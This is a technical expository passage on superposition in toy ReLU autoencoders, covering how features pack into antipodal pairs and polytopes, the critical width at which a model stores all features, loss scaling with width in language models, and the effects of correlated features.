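Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU models in this setting and found the same order. With dense features, the models stored only the five most important. As sparsity increased, the less important features began to share dimensions, at first in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones kept dimensions to themselves. At high sparsity, every stored feature shared dimensions, and the models had moved from antipodal pairs to arrangements with some positive overlaps and negative biases. A larger model, with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importance falling by 10% per feature, showed essentially a rescaled version of the same pattern.

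The table is least reliable at low q, where models can use arrangements other than antipodal pairs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a model with 32 features, eight dimensions and q = 0.05, with importance falling by 10% from each feature to the next. Training dropped the 10 least important features completely and represented the other 22 well. Eight dimensions can hold only 16 features in antipodal pairs, so some of the 22 must overlap positively. The cut-off still follows importance, as predicted.

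Features that share dimensions tend to have similar importance, because the most important features have their own dimensions and the model drops the least important. Among the features that share, however, pairing those of similar importance does not lower the loss. With directions of length 1 and zero biases, each pair adds q²/6 times the sum of its two importances to the loss, so the total is the same however the features are paired. If the lengths can vary, uneven pairs do slightly better. Suppose two features have importance 1, two have importance 0.1, and q = 0.18. The loss is 0.0118 if features of equal importance are paired, and at most 0.0110 if each important feature is paired with an unimportant one, because the model can shorten the unimportant feature's direction to reduce its interference with the important feature.

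If features 1 and 2 have activation probabilities q_1 and q_2, sharing a dimension adds (I_1 + I_2) q_1 q_2/6 to the loss, and dropping feature 2 adds I_2 q_2/3. Both amounts contain q_2, so it cancels when they are compared. Whether a rare feature should share a dimension or be left out therefore depends on how common its partner is, not on how rare it is itself. Its own rarity matters when several features could fill the same place, because storing a more common feature reduces the loss more.

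Guo and colleagues tested this competition in large models with equally important features whose frequencies fell off as a power law. The models were more likely to store common features, and the lengths of the stored directions also varied with frequency. As the hidden space grew, the models added features roughly in order of frequency.

### Packing points on a sphere

To see which arrangement is best for features that do share, it helps to remove everything else that can vary. Suppose all features are equally important, all biases are zero, and the model stores a fixed number of features with directions of length 1. On inputs with one active feature, the feature benefit term is then constant: each dropped feature adds 1/3 and each stored feature adds nothing. Only the crosstalk depends on the arrangement:

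(1/3) Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(cos θ_ij)²

Here θ_ij is the angle between the directions of features i and j. Each direction is a point on a sphere in m dimensions. Two points add to the loss only if they are less than 90 degrees apart.

Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves to minimize their electrical energy. *Energy minimization for eight points on the sphere* (Kryvonos, Liehr and Taylor, 2026) lists the proven solutions for an ordinary sphere. Two points sit at opposite ends, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. Five form a triangular bipyramid, with a triangle around the equator and a point at each pole, and six form an octahedron. Kryvonos and colleagues proved that eight points form a square antiprism, which has two parallel squares, one turned by 45 degrees relative to the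 other.

Several of these shapes turn up in trained models, but electrons repel each other at every distance, whereas the toy model's crosstalk disappears at 90 degrees. Many arrangements therefore tie at zero crosstalk. For five features in three dimensions, a triangular bipyramid has no positive overlaps, and neither does an octahedron with one corner missing. The solution can also depend on the exact form of the repulsion. For five points, Kryvonos and colleagues note that a square-based pyramid replaces the bipyramid if the repulsion falls off steeply enough with distance. They also show that for eight points, some smooth repulsive energies have a better solution than any square antiprism. A Thomson solution is therefore only a reasonable guess for the toy model.

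### Five features in a plane

A plane holds only four directions without positive overlap, so with five features the model must either drop one or accept some positive overlaps. In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. Only the neighbours interfere when one feature is active. The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.309, and there are ten ordered pairs of neighbours, so

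L_1 = 10 × 0.309² / 3 = 0.318

The alternative is to store four features as two antipodal pairs and drop the fifth. The pairs add nothing to L_1 and the dropped feature adds 1/3, so the total is 0.333. If two features instead get a dimension each and the other three are dropped, L_1 is 1.

The pentagon's loss is less than 5% lower than that of the two pairs. Inputs with two active features can reverse this, because the pentagon has a higher loss on them, with an L_2 of 2.24 compared with 2.00 for the pairs. The next table gives the expected loss over all inputs, still with zero biases and directions of length 1.

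| Code for five features | L_1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.318 | 0.0033 | 0.0182 | 0.0404 |
| Two antipodal pairs, one feature dropped | 0.333 | 0.0034 | 0.0183 | 0.0400 |
| Two dedicated dimensions, three features dropped | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.1000 |

The best code switches between this pentagon and the two pairs at about q = 0.07, and on either side of that value their losses are within a few percent of each other. Almost any further adjustment can therefore change which code has the lower loss. At q = 0.05, for example, predicting the dropped feature by its mean lowers the loss of the two pairs from 0.0183 to 0.0177, which is below the pentagon's loss.

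A bias reduces the pentagon's loss much more than the pairs' loss. With the best length and bias that Chen and colleagues found, the pentagon's L_1 falls from 0.318 to 0.079. The pairs have no crosstalk to remove in L_1, so their best length and bias remain 1 and 0, and only the loss from the dropped feature can be reduced. At q = 0.05, the adjusted pentagon has about half the expected loss of the two pairs.

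Biases probably explain why Elhage and colleagues found a pentagon at 90% sparsity, where the table slightly favors the pairs. The features in that model also differed in importance, which should have favored the pairs further by reducing the loss from dropping the fifth feature.

### The plateau and the clusters

Elhage and colleagues then looked for such shapes in a larger model, with 400 features and 30 dimensions. All features had the same importance and sparsity, so any structure had to come from the model rather than from differences between features. They divided the number of dimensions by the sum of the squared lengths of all feature directions. A stored feature has a squared length near 1 and a dropped one near 0, so the result is roughly the number of dimensions per stored feature.

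The number of dimensions per feature stayed close to 1 for dense features and then close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, rather than falling steadily as features became rarer. At 1/2, the features were arranged in antipodal pairs, so 30 dimensions held about 60 features. The total number of features made little difference as long as it was much larger than the number of dimensions, and doubling the dimensions doubled the number of stored features.

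The plateau is expected from L_1. Up to 60 features fit into 30 dimensions without positive overlap, and the 61st is the first to cause a false reading when a single feature is active. Adding features therefore reduces the loss much more up to 60 than beyond it.

An average can hide differences between features, so Elhage and colleagues also calculated each feature's capacity. The capacities clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction matched a particular shape.

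| Capacity | Shape | Features | Dimensions | Positive overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | none |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 | 2 | none |
| 1/2 | Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | none |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 | 2 | yes |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | yes |

Dropped features formed another cluster at 0. Elhage and colleagues think a cluster at 1 is missing because, when features are dense, a model does equally well if it stores mixtures of features, and individual capacities are then not fixed at any particular value.

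The packing argument explains the pairs better than the triangles and tetrahedra. None of these shapes has crosstalk when only one feature is active, but a pair stores two features per dimension, a triangle one and a half, and a tetrahedron one and a third. When hundreds of features are still unrepresented, pairs therefore give a lower L_1 than the other two shapes. Even counting inputs with several active features, pairs reduce the loss by more per dimension than triangles or tetrahedra at every q, if biases are zero and directions have length 1. The clusters at 2/3 and 3/4 must therefore depend on something this calculation leaves out, such as adjustable lengths and biases, or on training that stops short of the best arrangement.

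### Why the groups are orthogonal

Three-dimensional shapes can exist in a space of 30 dimensions because the features split into mutually orthogonal groups, each with a few dimensions of its own.

Some arrangements of features are built from smaller shapes in orthogonal subspaces, which Elhage and colleagues call tegum products, a term from geometry. They noticed this because some fractions were missing. A triangular bipyramid has five features in three dimensions, which would give 3/5 of a dimension each if the features shared equally. Elhage and colleagues found no cluster at 3/5, but found three features at 2/3 and two at 1/2, because the bipyramid consists of a triangle in one plane and an antipodal pair at right angles to it. Likewise, a pentagonal bipyramid has five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2, and an octahedron consists of three antipodal pairs.

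Toy Models of Superposition suggests that models favor arrangements that split features into mutually orthogonal groups because features in different groups can't interfere, which limits how many features disturb the reading of any one. When no two features have a positive dot product, the geometry requires this separation. For example, the three directions in a triangle of features add up to zero, so their dot products with any other feature's direction must also add up to zero. If none of these dot products is positive, all three must be zero, so the other feature is orthogonal to the whole triangle.

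The same argument works for any group of directions that cancel out when added with positive weights. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions and avoids positive overlaps must contain at least one such group, and every other feature is orthogonal to it. The smallest such group that spans d dimensions has d + 1 features. If their directions have equal length and are evenly spaced, each feature has a capacity of d/(d + 1), which is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 for d = 1, 2 and 3. Each of these groups stores only one more feature than it has dimensions, so a model can store the most features by using pairs, which take up one dimension each.

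This argument does not cover the pentagon or the square antiprism, which have positive overlaps. For those shapes, the split follows from the earlier result that features must form orthogonal groups if their capacities add up to exactly m. Ivanov and colleagues prove this result with the matrix WW^T, which sums all features' contributions to each direction of the hidden space. Under this condition, every feature direction must be an eigenvector of the matrix, meaning that the matrix stretches it without turning it. Eigenvectors of this matrix with different stretching factors are orthogonal, so the features fall into orthogonal groups, one for each factor. If p features of equal length share a group's d dimensions, each has a capacity of d/p.

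The trained models, with 1,024 features and 16 to 512 dimensions, came close to this limit, although a few features spread over several groups when sparsity was high.

Their theorem explains why small groups have capacities that are simple fractions, but not why the groups are small. All antipodal pairs of length 1 have the same stretching factor, so the theorem puts them in a single group and does not determine how the pairs are arranged within it. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the even spread of directions determines a unique shape only when there are d + 1 features in d dimensions. For example, a cube and a square antiprism can both hold eight features in three dimensions, each with a capacity of 3/8.

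The signs of the dot products between feature directions distinguish the cube from the antiprism. With directions of length 1 and zero biases, L_1 is 0.89 for the cube and 0.69 for the antiprism. An octahedron that drops two of the eight features has an L_1 of 0.67, so without biases the antiprism, like the pentagon, is almost tied with antipodal pairs.

### Making one feature rarer or more common

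Real features are unlikely to be equally frequent, so Elhage and colleagues tested how a regular shape changes when one feature's frequency differs from the rest. They trained models with five equally important features in two dimensions, keeping four features each active on 5% of inputs and varying the frequency of the fifth. For each frequency, they trained several models and kept the one with the lowest loss.

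When all five features were equally common, they formed a regular pentagon. If the fifth feature was more common than the others, their directions moved away from it, and if it was rarer, they moved closer. These changes were gradual until the fifth feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, or active on about 2% of inputs. The pentagon then collapsed into two antipodal pairs made up of the four common features, and the model stopped representing the rare one.

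The two pairs don't represent the rare fifth feature, and this omission adds less to the loss the rarer the feature is. In the pentagon, the four common features still interfere with each other and with the output for the fifth, however seldom the fifth is active. As the fifth feature becomes rarer, the loss of the pairs therefore falls faster than that of the pentagon and eventually drops below it.

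L_1 gives a rough estimate of where this should happen. A regular pentagon with zero biases has the same L_1 as two pairs when the fifth feature is about 6% rarer than the others. If the pentagon instead has the length and bias that are best for equal frequencies, the two are equal when the fifth feature is five times rarer. The observed factor of 2.5 lies between these values. It is below five partly because inputs with two active features add more loss to a pentagon than to two pairs.

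Some training runs ended in the worse of the two shapes, which let Elhage and colleagues plot the loss of each shape on both sides of the collapse. The two curves crossed where the best shape changed, so the collapse is a first-order change like those in the phase diagrams. Elhage and colleagues conclude that unequal features mostly deform the regular shapes and occasionally cause a jump from one shape to another. The experiment supports this for one unusual feature among five, but it is weaker evidence for models in which every feature has a different frequency.

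### Which shapes may be peculiar to the toy model

Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry was probably "at least partly idiosyncratic" to their model. They were less confident that the geometry would carry over to real networks than that superposition would.

Antipodal pairs depend on the ReLU and on nonnegative feature values. The quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues treats positive and negative overlaps alike. Shi and colleagues note that it favors one large group of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms several small ones. Having too few dimensions therefore doesn't always divide features into small groups.

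Shapes with positive overlaps are more fragile still, since they depend on the bias. For six features in a plane, with directions of length 1 and zero biases, a hexagon has an L_1 of 1, compared with 0.65 for a pentagon that drops the sixth feature and 0.67 for two pairs that drop two features. With the best lengths and biases, the hexagon has a lower L_1 than the pentagon. Using the losses that Chen and colleagues calculated for inputs with exactly one active feature, L_1 is 0.29 for the hexagon and 0.41 for the pentagon, or 0.37 if the pentagon model predicts the dropped feature by its mean.

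The hexagon achieves this with a bias of −0.618, which sets any feature value below about 0.35 to zero. Elhage and colleagues note that their models do not arrange six independent features as a hexagon. This may be because their inputs could have several active features, or because of training. Chen and colleagues never saw a model move from a pentagon to a hexagon during training, even on data where the hexagon has the lower loss.

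The arrangement also depends on the model's size. According to Guo and colleagues, pairs and polytopes occur when the numbers of active features and dimensions are both small. For large models, they treat the overlaps as random, with an average size set by the numbers of stored features and dimensions. This predicts the loss of their trained models well.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) analyzes a related model with separate weights for writing and reading. When that model is large, the diagonal entries of the matrix that replaces W^T W are all equal, and the off-diagonal entries are small and average zero. In a model made of antipodal pairs, by contrast, each row has one off-diagonal entry of −1, and its other off-diagonal entries are zero.

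## What happens to the balance when many features are active at once?

When dozens of features are active on every input, the model's reading of each feature contains crosstalk from many others, and the loss depends on the sum of that crosstalk rather than on any single pair of directions. Whether storing every feature lowers the loss depends mainly on how many dimensions the model has per active feature. Below a critical width, the best model leaves some features out, and the omitted features account for much of its loss. Above that width, it stores all of them, and the loss comes from crosstalk and the distortion needed to suppress it.

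### Crosstalk as a sum of many small terms

With 10,000 equally important features, each active with probability q = 0.005, 50 are active on average. Inputs with only one active feature are then far too rare for L_1 to be a good guide to the total loss. The reading of an absent feature is a sum of about 50 terms, some positive and some negative. If no small group of terms dominates, this sum is roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped), and a Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and variance.

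Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (*The Persian Rug*, 2024) checked this condition in trained ReLU autoencoders with up to 8,192 equally frequent features and separate matrices for writing and reading. For each row of the combined matrix, which takes the place of W^T W, they divided the sum of the cubed sizes of the off-diagonal entries by the 3/2 power of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 if a single entry causes all the crosstalk, as in an antipodal pair, and about 0.01 if 8,191 entries contribute equally. In the trained models, even the largest ratio across the rows fell towards 0 as the number of features grew.

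The features also became more alike. In a model with 512 features and q = 0.045, the diagonal entries were all close to 1.29 and the biases close to −0.18. If every feature has the same diagonal entry, the same bias and the same amount of crosstalk, the loss depends on just those three numbers. Training can set the first two freely, but the crosstalk has a minimum. If σ² is its variance relative to a feature's own signal, and active features are uniform between 0 and 1, then

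σ² ≥ (q/3 − q²/4)(n/m − 1)

This is the linear model's lower bound on interference, shared equally among the n features and multiplied by the variance of one feature.

Cowsik and colleagues then built a matrix that reaches the minimum, using a regular pattern of positive and negative entries that looks like a Persian rug. They tuned only the diagonal value and the bias, and the loss was essentially the same as in trained models. Only the combined size of the overlaps has much effect in these large models, whereas in a small model the individual overlaps determine whether the features form a pentagon or two antipodal pairs.

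### Choosing how many features to store

The theory of Cowsik and colleagues treats all features alike, so it can't describe a model that stores some and drops others. Guo and colleagues add that possibility. They write r for the number of represented features and split the average loss per feature into two parts:

L = (r/n) L_rep + ((n − r)/n) L_unrep

L_rep is the average error on a represented feature and L_unrep the average error on a dropped one. In their data, active features are uniform between 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. If E is the average number of active features, then q = E/n, and a dropped feature predicted by its mean has the error

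L_unrep = (4/3)(E/n) − (E/n)²

For a represented feature, they replace the crosstalk with Gaussian noise that has a mean of 0. Its variance, again relative to the feature's own signal, is

E_r × (4/3) × (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

Here E_r is the number of represented features active on the input, and 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. The last factor is the smallest possible mean squared overlap among r directions of equal length in m dimensions, so the calculation assumes training spreads the directions as evenly as possible.

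With 10,000 features, 50 of them active, and 1,000 dimensions, storing everything gives this noise a standard deviation of about 0.24. Absent features outnumber active ones by 199 to 1, so even noise this small compared with the average active value of 1 adds up. With directions of length 1 and no biases, the ReLU removes the negative half of the noise, but the positive half still adds a total squared error of about 300 per input, compared with about 66 if the model stored nothing.

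A negative bias makes full storage worthwhile. Guo and colleagues choose the common length and bias that minimize the loss, and the total is then about 8 under their approximation for small crosstalk. Under the same approximation, for these numbers of features, about 13% of this loss comes from false readings of absent features and 36% from crosstalk added to the values of active ones. The remaining half is distortion. The bias subtracts the same amount from every active feature, and longer directions partly make up for this, so large values come out too high and small values too low.

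In the linear split, this last kind of error would count toward the feature benefit term, because the model returns the wrong amount of the feature's own signal. Here the error exists only because the bias has to suppress crosstalk, so the two terms still don't separate cleanly when many features are active.

Cowsik and colleagues also conclude that most of the error comes from estimating the values of active features, not from identifying which features are active. They prove that giving a decoder the exact set of active features would improve how the loss scales with sparsity and width by at most logarithmic factors, as long as the decoder reads each feature separately.

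### The critical width

The last step is to choose r, anywhere from m to n, so that the total loss is lowest. When the hidden space is large compared with the number of active features, but much smaller than r, the error on a represented feature is approximately

L_rep ≈ (2/3) × E² r / (n² m) × log(n/E)

where log is the natural logarithm. This error is itself proportional to r, because every stored feature adds crosstalk to the others. The total error on stored features therefore grows with r², while the total error on dropped features falls in proportion as r rises.

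The next table shows the total squared error per input that these formulas give for 10,000 features with 50 active, at two widths. Crosstalk is not really small at these widths, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but are not precise predictions.

| Features stored | Error on dropped features | Error on stored features, m = 200 | Total, m = 200 | Total, m = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 44.4 | 38.9 |
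| 7,500 | 16.7 | 24.8 | 41.5 | 29.1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 22.1 |

With 200 dimensions, storing about three quarters of the features gives the lowest loss. With 400, it is best to store them all. The best r is mn / (E log(n/E)), which reaches n at the critical width

m* = E log(n/E)

For this experiment, that simplified formula gives a rough estimate of 50 × log 200, or about 265 dimensions. In the trained models, Guo and colleagues place the full-representation phase at widths of 350 and above.

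A simpler comparison, between the average errors of a stored feature and a dropped one, would put the change at about 132 dimensions, half the estimated width, where the two errors are equal. Between 132 and 265 dimensions, the average stored feature adds less to the loss than a dropped one would, but storing the last few features still raises the total loss because they add crosstalk to all the others.

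The critical width depends much more on the number of active features, E, than on the total number, n. Doubling E from 50 to 100 raises the estimate from 265 to 461, whereas doubling n from 10,000 to 20,000 with E still at 50 raises it only to 300. Guo and colleagues trained models with different values of E to test this scaling, and the transitions lined up when they divided the widths by E log(n/E).

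The constant in front of the formula is less reliable. It is 1 when values are spread uniformly from 0 up to a maximum, and the formula predicts that it falls when active values vary less. In trained models, the critical width rose instead. A numerical version of the theory, which does not assume small crosstalk, correctly predicts that the width rises.

The same growth appears in compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a sparse vector from a small number of measurements. Shi and colleagues note that a decoder that searches for a sparse input can succeed with a width proportional to the number of non-zero features, up to a logarithmic factor. Such a decoder can recover the input exactly, but a linear readout followed by a ReLU always leaves some error. At the toy model's critical width, storing every feature becomes worthwhile, but recovery is still imperfect.

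### What the trained models did

The experiment with 10,000 features, 50 of them active, supported the main prediction. At small widths, the identical features split into a stored group and a dropped group, and their biases formed two clusters that matched these groups. At large widths, the features formed a single group with nearly equal lengths and biases.

Guo and colleagues counted the represented features by squaring the sum of the feature directions' squared lengths, then dividing by the sum of the lengths' fourth powers. This gives k if k directions have equal length and the rest have length zero. The count rose continuously with width until it reached 10,000, whereas the phase diagram for two features had abrupt jumps at its boundaries. The count was always larger than m, so there was superposition on both sides of the transition, even when the model dropped many features.

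The loss fell slowly with width at first. Most of it came from dropped features, and their individual errors do not depend on m. Above the transition it fell approximately as 1/m, and the formula for full representation becomes

L ≈ (2/3) × E² / (mn) × log(n/E)

The earlier theory of Cowsik and colleagues has the same two regimes. In it, the loss per feature is proportional to q when m/n is much smaller than q, and roughly proportional to q² n/m when m/n is much larger than q. Since q = E/n, the transition between regimes happens when m is comparable to E, apart from a logarithmic factor.

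These results are more stable than those for small models. Ten random starts gave almost the same losses and numbers of represented features, and training for 50,000 steps instead of 30,000 changed nothing.

The Gaussian approximation slightly overestimates the loss in the full-representation phase. To find out why, Guo and colleagues trained models with all directions forced to the same length. The overlaps had the smallest possible variance, as assumed, but the crosstalk was not quite symmetric at larger widths. Large positive values were rarer than in a Gaussian with the same variance, which lowers the loss because only large positive crosstalk gets past the bias and the ReLU. Replacing the Gaussian with the measured distribution made the predicted loss match the trained models' loss. The advantage of negative overlap, which produces antipodal pairs in small models, therefore remains as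 a slight skew that disappears as m/n approaches 0.

### Unequal frequencies

In Guo and colleagues' models with power-law frequencies, the critical width rose and the loss fell as the frequencies became more uneven while the average number of active features stayed constant. Full representation takes more dimensions because the last features to be added are now rarer than average. Leaving them out adds little to the loss, but storing them still adds crosstalk.

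The basic theory could not explain the fall in loss. If crosstalk is the same on every feature, the formula for full representation depends only on the average activation probability. But in the trained models, the more common features had higher leverage scores, meaning they took up a larger fraction of a dimension. They therefore received less crosstalk and needed less filtering, so their directions were shorter and their biases less negative.

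An extension of the theory that allows for unequal feature frequencies predicts the direction of each change but overestimates its size. It assumes that frequencies differ only slightly, but the most common feature in the test was about five times as frequent as the average. The two-phase description fails when frequencies are very uneven. With probabilities proportional to 1/i², where i is the feature's rank, the lengths varied continuously even at small widths, so the features no longer formed separate stored and dropped groups.

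### Two ways for loss to fall with width

Liu and colleagues had already studied how loss depends on width, but they used weight decay to control the amount of superposition instead of letting it result from minimizing the loss. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. Strong weight decay left roughly as many represented features as dimensions, which they call weak superposition. Negative weight decay, which pushes each direction towards length 1, produced strong superposition, with all or nearly all features represented.

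With weak superposition, the loss is mainly the error from missing features. If the k most common features are stored perfectly, it is approximately

L ≈ (4/3) Σ_{i>k} q_i

where q_i is the activation probability of the feature with rank i. How fast the loss falls therefore depends on how common the next features are. If q_i is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the model stores m features, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss. Liu and colleagues found that measured losses closely followed the sum over missing features. If frequencies do not follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

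With strong superposition, the loss comes from crosstalk between features, and geometry largely determines how the loss falls as the model gets wider. In a model of width m, the squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so its average squared overlap with a random direction is 1/m. Even the most evenly spread directions have a mean squared overlap close to 1/m when the number of features n is much larger than m. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the mean squared overlap, whether the directions are random or evenly spread.

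To test this, Liu and colleagues trained models with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions (m). They fitted the loss to a power of 1/m, with an expected exponent of 1. The fitted exponent was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. The losses were also much lower than in the corresponding models with weak superposition.

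This rule has an exception when a few features are much more common than the rest. For α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m, with an exponent close to 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues suggest that about m²/2 of the most common features can spread out with small and nearly equal overlaps, and that the remaining, rarer features would then cause most of the loss. This is a conjecture, because they could not solve for the best directions.

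Unlike Guo and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that the loss with strong superposition grew roughly in proportion to the number of active features, not its square. But they tested 1,000 features of unequal frequency, with at most about 7.5 active on average, whereas the quadratic law assumes many active features. When only a few are active, inputs with a single source of crosstalk are still common, and the loss from those inputs does grow in proportion to the number of active features. This probably explains the difference, although the two studies also trained their models differently.

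### Does the same mechanism operate in language models?

Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The feature's direction is the token's row in the output matrix, which turns the final hidden vector into a score for every token.

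The models had far more tokens than dimensions, and every token had a direction of non-zero length, so the models counted as having strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent near 1, within the range where the toy model's loss falls as 1/m. The mean squared overlap between token directions also fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were noisy.

They then measured the loss of each model on four datasets and fitted

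loss = C / m^a + constant

with the same C and a for all models, and a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. They obtained a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results for the Chinchilla models, a family trained to study how loss depends on size. Both are close to the predicted 1.

This is good evidence that loss falls approximately as 1/m across these models, but weaker evidence that crosstalk is the reason. The overlap measurement adds little support for crosstalk, because random directions would also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. Tokens are also only a stand-in for features, since a language model has to represent many things besides the next token.

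Liu and colleagues argue that small overlaps should affect a language model's loss in the same way, even though that loss is not squared error. To a first approximation, the part of the loss that depends on width is proportional to the squared overlaps. But the calculation assumes that the final hidden vector points exactly at the correct token, so it covers errors in the output layer but not in the layers that produce the hidden vector.

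The largest difficulty is that wider language models usually have more layers too. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as about m^2.5, so a fit on width alone can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers should contribute their own error, which might also fall with an exponent near 1.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate these effects. They fit the loss as a sum of four parts: one that falls with training time, one proportional to 1/m, one inversely proportional to the number of layers, and a constant. The Pythia models agree with this formula but cover too small a range of sizes for strong conclusions about width and depth. The Chinchilla models cover a wider range and fit better. According to the formula, if computing power is divided optimally between model size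 and training, the width term makes up one third of the loss that could still be removed.

In these fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and estimated only the size of each part. The fits therefore show that a 1/m term is compatible with the data, but they do not independently measure its exponent or show that crosstalk causes the term. Testing the cause would require changing the overlaps in a language model while keeping its width, depth and training the same, then checking whether the loss changes as predicted.

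## Is crosstalk still a cost when features occur together?

If two features tend to be active together, overlapping directions can lower the loss, because crosstalk from one feature can supply part of the other's missing signal. The split into feature benefit and interference leaves this effect out because it assumes that features are independent, which features of real data often aren't. For example, a text that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas".

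### The term that independence removed

In the linear model with the best bias, the error in output i is the feature's own shortfall, (1 − ||W_i||²) z_i, minus the crosstalk it receives,

c_i = Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) z_j

Here z_i is again the feature's deviation from its average. Squaring and averaging the error gives

E[(x_i − x'_i)²] = (1 − ||W_i||²)² v_i + Var(c_i) − 2(1 − ||W_i||²) Cov(z_i, c_i)

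The first part is the feature benefit term, the second is interference, and the third is a cross term between the two. If features are independent, the covariance is zero and the cross term disappears. Independence also simplifies the interference term, because crosstalk from different sources then neither reinforces nor cancels on average.

When features are correlated, the cross term can have either sign. Suppose W_i has length less than 1, so the model returns too little of feature i. If the crosstalk tends to be high when the feature is high, it reduces the shortfall and the cross term is negative, but if it tends to be low then, it increases the shortfall and the cross term is positive.

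### Two correlated features in one dimension

Suppose two equally important features each have variance v, their correlation is r, and the model has one dimension to store them in. The code [1, 0] stores only the first feature. The code [0.71, 0.71] stores both along the same direction, so each output is half of its own feature plus half of the other. The table gives each code's total loss in units of v and includes the code with opposite directions for comparison.

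| Correlation r | [1, 0] | [0.71, 0.71] | [0.71, −0.71] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

At r = 0, the result is the same tie as in the linear model. Any positive correlation breaks the tie in favour of the shared direction. The loss for that direction is 1 − r, because its feature benefit and interference terms are both 0.5 at every r and its cross term is −r. At r = 1, the two features always deviate from their averages by the same amount, so half of one plus half of the other reconstructs each feature exactly.

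The loss of [1, 0] doesn't change with r because the tied readout has no direction for the second feature. A separate readout could estimate the second feature from the first, which would lower the loss to 1 − r². That is still higher than 1 − r unless r is 0 or 1.

Crosstalk can be harmful on balance even in the best code. If we could delete only the crosstalk from [0.71, 0.71], the loss would be 0.5, so crosstalk lowers the loss only when r is above 0.5. When r is between 0 and 0.5, the shared direction is still the best choice, but only because no code can return half of each feature from one dimension without crosstalk.

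The shared direction is the first principal component of the two features. Principal components are orthogonal directions in the data, ranked by how much the data vary along them. When both directions are scaled to length 1, the sum of the features has variance v(1 + r) and the difference has variance v(1 − r). Keeping only the sum leaves an error of v(1 − r).

### What changes with a ReLU

With a ReLU, the correlation coefficient matters less than how often the features are active together. Guo and colleagues write the loss from an antipodal pair as the probability that both features are active, q_12, multiplied by the average error when they are. For the toy model's usual features, the loss is q_12/3. By the same method, the aligned code [0.71, 0.71] has a loss of q/3 − q_12/4.

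The next table compares these two codes with dropping one feature, at q = 0.1 and equal importance. The two codes have zero biases, and the model that drops a feature predicts that feature's mean.

| How the two features occur | Drop one | Antipodal pair | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.031 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Independently | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| Always together | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

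The best arrangement changes between the first row and the last. The aligned code becomes better than the antipodal pair when each feature is active on more than 4/7 of the inputs that contain the other. For independent features that fraction is q, so 4/7 was also the crossover for common features earlier.

Rare features that never occur together have only a weak negative correlation, about −0.08 at q = 0.1. This would barely affect the loss in the linear model, but with a ReLU the antipodal pair has no loss.

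### Correlated and anti-correlated features in trained models

Elhage and colleagues trained ReLU models on correlated and anti-correlated sets of features. In a correlated set, all features are active on the same inputs, although their values are independent. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is active at a time. They compare a correlated set to the fur, ears and eyes of an animal, which tend to appear in the same picture.

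The clearest results came from models that represented two sets of two features in two dimensions. These models placed correlated features at right angles and anti-correlated features in opposite directions. The formula for the antipodal pair explains both arrangements. Four features fit in a plane as two antipodal pairs, and the loss depends on which features are paired. Pairing correlated features with each other would give a total loss of 2q/3, while pairing features from different sets gives 2q²/3, which is one-tenth as much at q = 0.1. When the features within a set are anti-correlated, pairing them with each other reduces the loss to zero.

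The same thing happened in three dimensions with two sets of three correlated features. After training, the features usually formed an octahedron in which each antipodal pair had one feature from each set.

In a larger model, two sets of ten correlated features shared ten dimensions. The model as a whole was in superposition, but the feature directions within each set were nearly orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. If only one set is active on an input, its features hardly interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues suggest that methods such as principal component analysis could be reliable on such inputs.

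Models can't always place correlated features at right angles. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, they arranged the six features as a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. A hexagon has six positive overlaps between neighbours, and three of these are between features that are always active together. Positive crosstalk within such a pair can't produce a false reading of an absent feature, because both features are present whenever either one is.

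As the features became denser, the pairs merged one after another. The approximate ranges were as follows.

| Activation probability | Result for three correlated pairs in two dimensions |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Close to principal component analysis |

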